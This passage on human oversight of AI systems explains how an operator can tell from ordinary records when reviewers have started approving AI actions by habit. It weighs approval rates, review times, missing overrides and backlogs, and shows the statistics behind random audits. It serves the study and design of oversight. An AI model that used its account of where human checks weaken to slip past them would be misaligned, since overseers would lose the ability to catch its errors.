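An operator can't run a full test every week, but its ordinary records can show when another one is due. Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total approval | Reviewers approve by habit | Almost all requests are harmless | Plant some dangerous requests |
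| Shrinking review times | Reviewers have stopped reading | They have gained experience, or the display has improved | Compare fast and slow reviewers on the same planted faults |
| No overrides | Supervisors miss errors or are afraid to intervene | The system has made no errors that needed correcting | Have a second expert check a random sample |
| Growing backlog | There are too few reviewers, who may soon start to skim | Many requests arrived at once, or some hard cases need more time | Track arrivals, hours per case and the age of the oldest case |

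Approval rates are particularly easy to misread. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. At 200 actions a day, the two differ by an average of one rejection every five days. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones approves about 95%, and so looks more critical than the perfect reviewer.

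European and British data protection guidance says regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if people agree with it too often. Green objects that demanding more overrides won't make those overrides better, because a reviewer with a quota of rejections could meet it by rejecting harmless requests. He argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

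Reviews may be shorter because the organisation rewards speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI output quickly instead of examining it. Reviewers may also hand the checking to another AI. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, relays a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Records of their work could have shown fast, consistent grading.

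When supervisors never override a system, a random check of its output can show whether they had anything to correct. If a second expert finds no errors among 300 decisions, the true error rate is probably below 1%. That would be reassuring for a program that sorts customer emails, but if a drone endangered someone on one flight in 1,000, a check of 300 flights would miss the problem about three times in four.

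A growing backlog can mean that reviewers are refusing to rush. The operator should look at least as closely at a backlog that disappears without extra staff or fewer requests, because reviewers may have cleared it by reading less of each request.
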